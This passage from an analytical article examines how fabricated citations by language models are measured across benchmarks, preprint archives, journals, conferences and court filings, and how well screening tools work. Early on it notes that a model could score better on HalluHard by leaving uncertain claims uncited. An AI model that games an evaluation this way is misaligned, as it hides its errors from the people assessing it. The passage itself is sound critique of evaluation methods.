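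Some checks skip claims that have no citation. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, one per sentence. Four have citations that support them, and the other six are invented and have no citation. HalluHard's extraction program takes only claims with references, so the answer would have a hallucination rate of 0%. Its citation recall under ALCE would be 40%. HalluHard instructs models to cite a source for every factual claim, but a model that ignored the instruction whenever it was unsure would score better. *DEEPRUBRIC* adds a step in which a model decides which uncited sentences needed a source. This step covers uncited claims without penalizing every transitional sentence, but it adds another judgment that can be wrong.

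Finally, paywalls, sites that block automated visits and badly converted PDFs can all prevent a check, and researchers count these cases differently. Onweller and colleagues treat a page that their program can't open as a failed link. Fan and colleagues don't count an access problem as a hallucination, and they calculate their rates only from claims they could verify. They also left out Gemini's web search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned.

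The treatment of citations that can't be opened can change the measured failure rate. Suppose that of 100 citations, 60 support their claims, 15 don't, and 25 lead to pages that won't open. The failure rate is 20% if the unopened pages are left out and 40% if they count as failures, while the true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 40%. Leaving them out also favors a model that cites mostly paywalled journals, because its errors there aren't counted. It is better to report the three numbers separately.

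Some closed sources are accessible through a library subscription or a copy that the user supplies. A free preprint may also work, though it can differ from the published version. If only the abstract is available, it can confirm or contradict a claim about the paper's main result but few other claims, because it leaves out most of the paper.

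## Fabricated references in the published record: what existing checks let through

Authors, editors and reviewers can all look up a paper's references before it is published in a journal, but many don't. In a survey for *GhostCite*, a study of citations in computer science, 39 of 94 researchers admitted pasting in bibliography entries without checking them, and 23 of 30 reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly.

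*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest count of fabricated references that get past existing checks. It covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Most of the papers are preprints, which authors post online before peer review, from arXiv (mathematics, physics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The rest are a random tenth of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal papers.

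### Counting the excess over the old error rate

Zhao and colleagues looked for each reference by its title:

1. They searched an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed entries that were probably not academic references. This cut the unmatched share to 2.33%.
3. They extracted the remaining titles again, in case the software had misread them, and repeated the search. This left 1.54%.
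4. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if it had a clear match there, or if several papers cited a work with the same title.

The last rule lets through an invented work that several papers cite.

Some references that still had no match are real works that the indexes lack or the software misread. The rate of such failures stayed about the same each year until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, so Zhao and colleagues treat that earlier rate as a baseline and count only the excess over it.

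Suppose that 50 references in 10,000 had no match before 2023 and 90 have none now. The method estimates that 40 of the 90 are fabricated but doesn't identify which ones. It is good enough for measuring fabrication across an archive, but an unmatched reference picked at random would have only a 44% chance of being fabricated, which is far too weak a basis for accusing an author.

| Collection | Fabricated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
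|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 fabricated references, assuming that the trends up to August continued until December. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, whose figure was apparently projected from the one-in-ten sample.

The method also assumes that ordinary search failures would have stayed at their old rate. That rate may have risen, because recent papers cite recent work that the indexes may not have picked up yet. But language models very likely explain much of the excess, since it is larger in arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of machine-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44) and in individual papers with such signs. The method can also undercount fabricated references, because a search by title misses those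 that pair a real title with invented authors.

On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. The typical affected paper therefore has one or two fabricated references in an otherwise real bibliography, and a reviewer is unlikely to spot them by reading down the list. Recognizing a researcher's name doesn't help either, because when fabricated references on arXiv named real researchers, those researchers had 69% more publications than the ones named in comparable real references.

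### Past the moderators and into the journals

Moderators screen submissions to arXiv with some help from software. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, 78.8% of all nonexistent references were in accepted manuscripts. The moderators do not audit reference lists. They reject manuscripts for other faults, which often occur together with fabricated references, so the 78.8% figure mostly shows how much an archive lets in when nobody checks the references.

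To see whether journal editors and reviewers catch the fabricated references that preprint servers miss, Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions. They report that 85.3% of the nonexistent references remained in the published versions. Some of the unmatched references were presumably to real works missing from the indexes. Journals have no reason to remove those, so the share of true fabrications that remained could be lower.

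The comparison also covers only papers that a journal accepted, so it leaves out manuscripts that editors rejected because of a fake reference. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, quotes Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, who rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references. Grounded AI, a company that sells a reference checker, reports that its tool flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published papers. Journals may therefore stop many of the worst manuscripts, but they seldom correct the bibliographies of those they accept.

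A journal's impact is a poor guide to its rate of fabricated references, except at the extremes. In PubMed Central, the rate was markedly higher in the lowest-impact tenth of journals and markedly lower in the top tenth. Among the rest, it varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

### Studies that check references one by one

*GhostCite* labels individual references instead of estimating an excess. It covers 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Software compared titles and flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references, and a team of 16 then spent about a month searching for the flagged references by hand. They found that 1,301 were real publications and 490 were blogs, code repositories and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid; 603 could not be traced and 136 described a real work incorrectly. The share of papers with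 at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and was 1.61% in 2025.

The rate was already between 0.76% and 0.98% in the years before 2025, including those before ChatGPT, so people and ordinary software must have produced many of these errors. Sixteen papers give the same wrong title for a paper on a method called AugMix. *GhostCite* traces the error to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a peer-review website. A study that labelled every invalid reference a machine fabrication would blame language models for mistakes like this one.

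Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Software found 2,950 papers with a suspicious reference, and the researchers confirmed a fabricated reference in 295 of them. The share of papers with a confirmed fabrication rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

Their 2024 figure is well below *GhostCite*'s average, probably because their rules are stricter. If a similar real work existed, they counted a reference as fabricated only when at least two details, such as the title and the authors, were wrong. The AugMix error might not have qualified. They also considered only references that mentioned their field's conferences or arXiv.

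Both studies report shares of papers, whereas Zhao and colleagues report shares of references, so 0.39% is not the smallest of these rates. If a paper has 40 references and each independently has a 0.39% chance of being fabricated, about 14% of papers will contain at least one fabrication. The true share is lower because fabrications cluster, but it is probably still well above 2.59%. The gap is partly real, because arXiv includes manuscripts that no conference would accept, and partly a result of method, because the smaller studies count only confirmed fabrications.

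Two estimates for PubMed Central differ even more. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, summarizes a letter in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who used PubMed identifiers to check 97.1 million references. They found 4,046 fabrications in 2,810 papers. In the last quarter of 2025, the rate was 51 per 10,000 papers. Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 0.27% of references, at about 51 references per article, is equivalent to nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers. Invented references often have no PubMed identifier, so Topaz and colleagues probably missed many. The excess reported by Zhao and colleagues may also include many references that were not fabricated. Both studies found that the problem grew quickly, but their estimates of its size differ by a factor of more than 20.

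### What a screening tool would flag

If moderators miss most fabrications, running every submission through a reference checker could catch many of them, but most of its flags would be on real references. At arXiv's rate of 0.39%, 10,000 references contain about 39 fabrications and 9,961 real works. A checker that catches 95% of fabrications and wrongly flags 5% of real references, as Shi and colleagues' tool did on real manuscripts, would flag 37 fabrications and 498 real references. About one in 14 of those 535 flags would be right.

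Automatic rejection would be worse than you would expect from that ratio, because one false flag is enough to reject a manuscript. If false flags occur independently at a rate of 5%, a manuscript with 40 real references has an 87% chance of getting at least one. In practice, a badly formatted bibliography produces many false flags at once, so more manuscripts get none, but the clustering would have to be extreme to make the policy tolerable. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.37%, and even then about one sound manuscript in seven would get a flag.

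The same checker is much more useful when a person reviews the references it flags. That person looks up 535 references instead of 10,000 and still finds 37 of the 39 fabrications. This is still considerable work, as *GhostCite*'s month of searching shows, and a chatbot can't simply take it over. When the researchers asked 13 language models whether 100 references were valid, the average accuracy was 38%, which is worse than guessing. The newer chatbots that Ali and Elawady tested were much better at identifying nonexistent works.

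Counting the suspicious references in each paper helps to decide which papers to check first. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a fabrication in only 5% of the papers with one suspicious reference but in 77% of those with four or more. Rejecting only papers with four or more would still fail as a rule, because it would catch just 59 of the 295 papers that contained a fabrication.

Automatic checks sometimes flag genuine references. The publisher Frontiers runs a check on submissions that flags possible problems with references in about 5% of manuscripts. Its head of research integrity, Elena Vicario, told *Nature* that some flagged references turn out to be sound. *Nature* ran its own test with the company Grounded AI, starting from more than 4,000 publications from 2025. Journalists checked the 100 that the company's tool ranked as most suspicious. In 65 they found at least one reference to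 a work that did not seem to exist, and in 22 the references were genuine. In the other 13 they couldn't tell, for example because a reference named a regional journal in another language.

Naddaf and Quill extrapolate from the 65 and estimate that more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million publications from 2025 are affected. The true number may well be higher, because their sample came from five large publishers and they checked only the top 100.

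### What archives, conferences and publishers do about it

In 2026 arXiv began threatening authors with a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they failed to check a language model's output. According to Tay, such evidence includes fabricated references, chatbot comments left in the text and placeholder data. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's work before arXiv will take it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the rule in a thread on X and explained it to *Nature*.

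Requiring incontrovertible evidence is sensible because checkers are often wrong. A title's absence from every database does not meet that standard. A reference whose stated journal, volume and pages belong to a different article comes closer, although the citing author may have copied it from someone else. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper, supposedly presented at ACL in 2024, that other papers already cite.

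A second rule has limited each submitter to two papers a month since October 2026, as Torres (2026) reports in *No. 028*. The archive received about 40,400 submissions that September, and Gault (2026) reports that the number had doubled in two years and that moderators were struggling to keep up. The cap limits how many papers one careless author can post, but it does not detect fabricated references.

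The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, used GPTZero software to screen more than 700,000 references in submissions to its 2026 meeting. The software flagged 9,000 references, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for manual checking. The chairs rejected every manuscript in which they found a fabricated reference, but declined to say how many they rejected for this reason, so outsiders can't calculate how often the flags were right.

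Sakai and colleagues argue against such penalties. They point out that authors may have taken a false entry from a database in good faith, and that reviewers accepted the affected papers for their substance. They would rather give authors a tool to check references before submission and encourage corrections afterwards, which the ACL's online archive allows. This seems right for a sound paper with a single bad reference, but less convincing for one with nine, because that many are unlikely to come from a faulty database.

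Publishers also differ in how they handle fabricated references. Springer Nature withdraws submissions that contain them, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject the submission, or ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected. Johnston bars the authors from resubmitting the work to her journal. After publication, publishers usually choose between correcting the work and retracting it. The *International Dental Journal* corrected a paper that included a garbled reference suggested by ChatGPT. Springer Nature retracted a machine learning book after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references. The ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini propose treating fabricated references as research misconduct when they serve as data, as in a review article, because inventing the studies under review amounts to inventing the results.

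### Invented cases in court

Court filings have the same problem, and opposing lawyers have a strong motive to check each other's citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for the decisions, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

The best-known count is Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represent themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

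Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, includes a case in his database if the court found or implied that a party relied on fabricated material from an AI system, and he makes some exceptions where someone alleged AI use but no one confirmed it. He does not test the filings for machine writing. Many entries list ChatGPT or another product as the tool, but others list only "Implied". One of these is an Australian appeal in which the judges called the cited authorities fictitious and remarked that the appellant may have had help, perhaps from a program such as ChatGPT. Although it is usually reasonable to infer that a language model invented such authorities, the court established only that they did not exist.

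Lee (2026) is more explicit about this in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warning that his 100 entries include confirmed, suspected and disputed cases, and that a listing does not establish that anyone used AI. He lists 64 entries under people without a lawyer and 18 under lawyers or law firms.

Charlotin's quarterly count of cases now seems to be falling. He recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools. The recent figures will probably rise somewhat, because decisions reach the database late. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May, but if the quarterly figures go by date of decision, courts had by then decided roughly 1,600 of the cases now in it, so well over a hundred were added later. A similar backlog now wouldn't cancel the decline.

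These counts include only fabrications that a court noticed and wrote about. No comparable count exists of those that courts missed. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered.

It is less clear whether the scientific literature has also improved. At the end of November, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past", but the large counts stop before then. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, with the rate still climbing. The *Lancet* letter found at least one fabricated reference in 1 in 458 papers in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.
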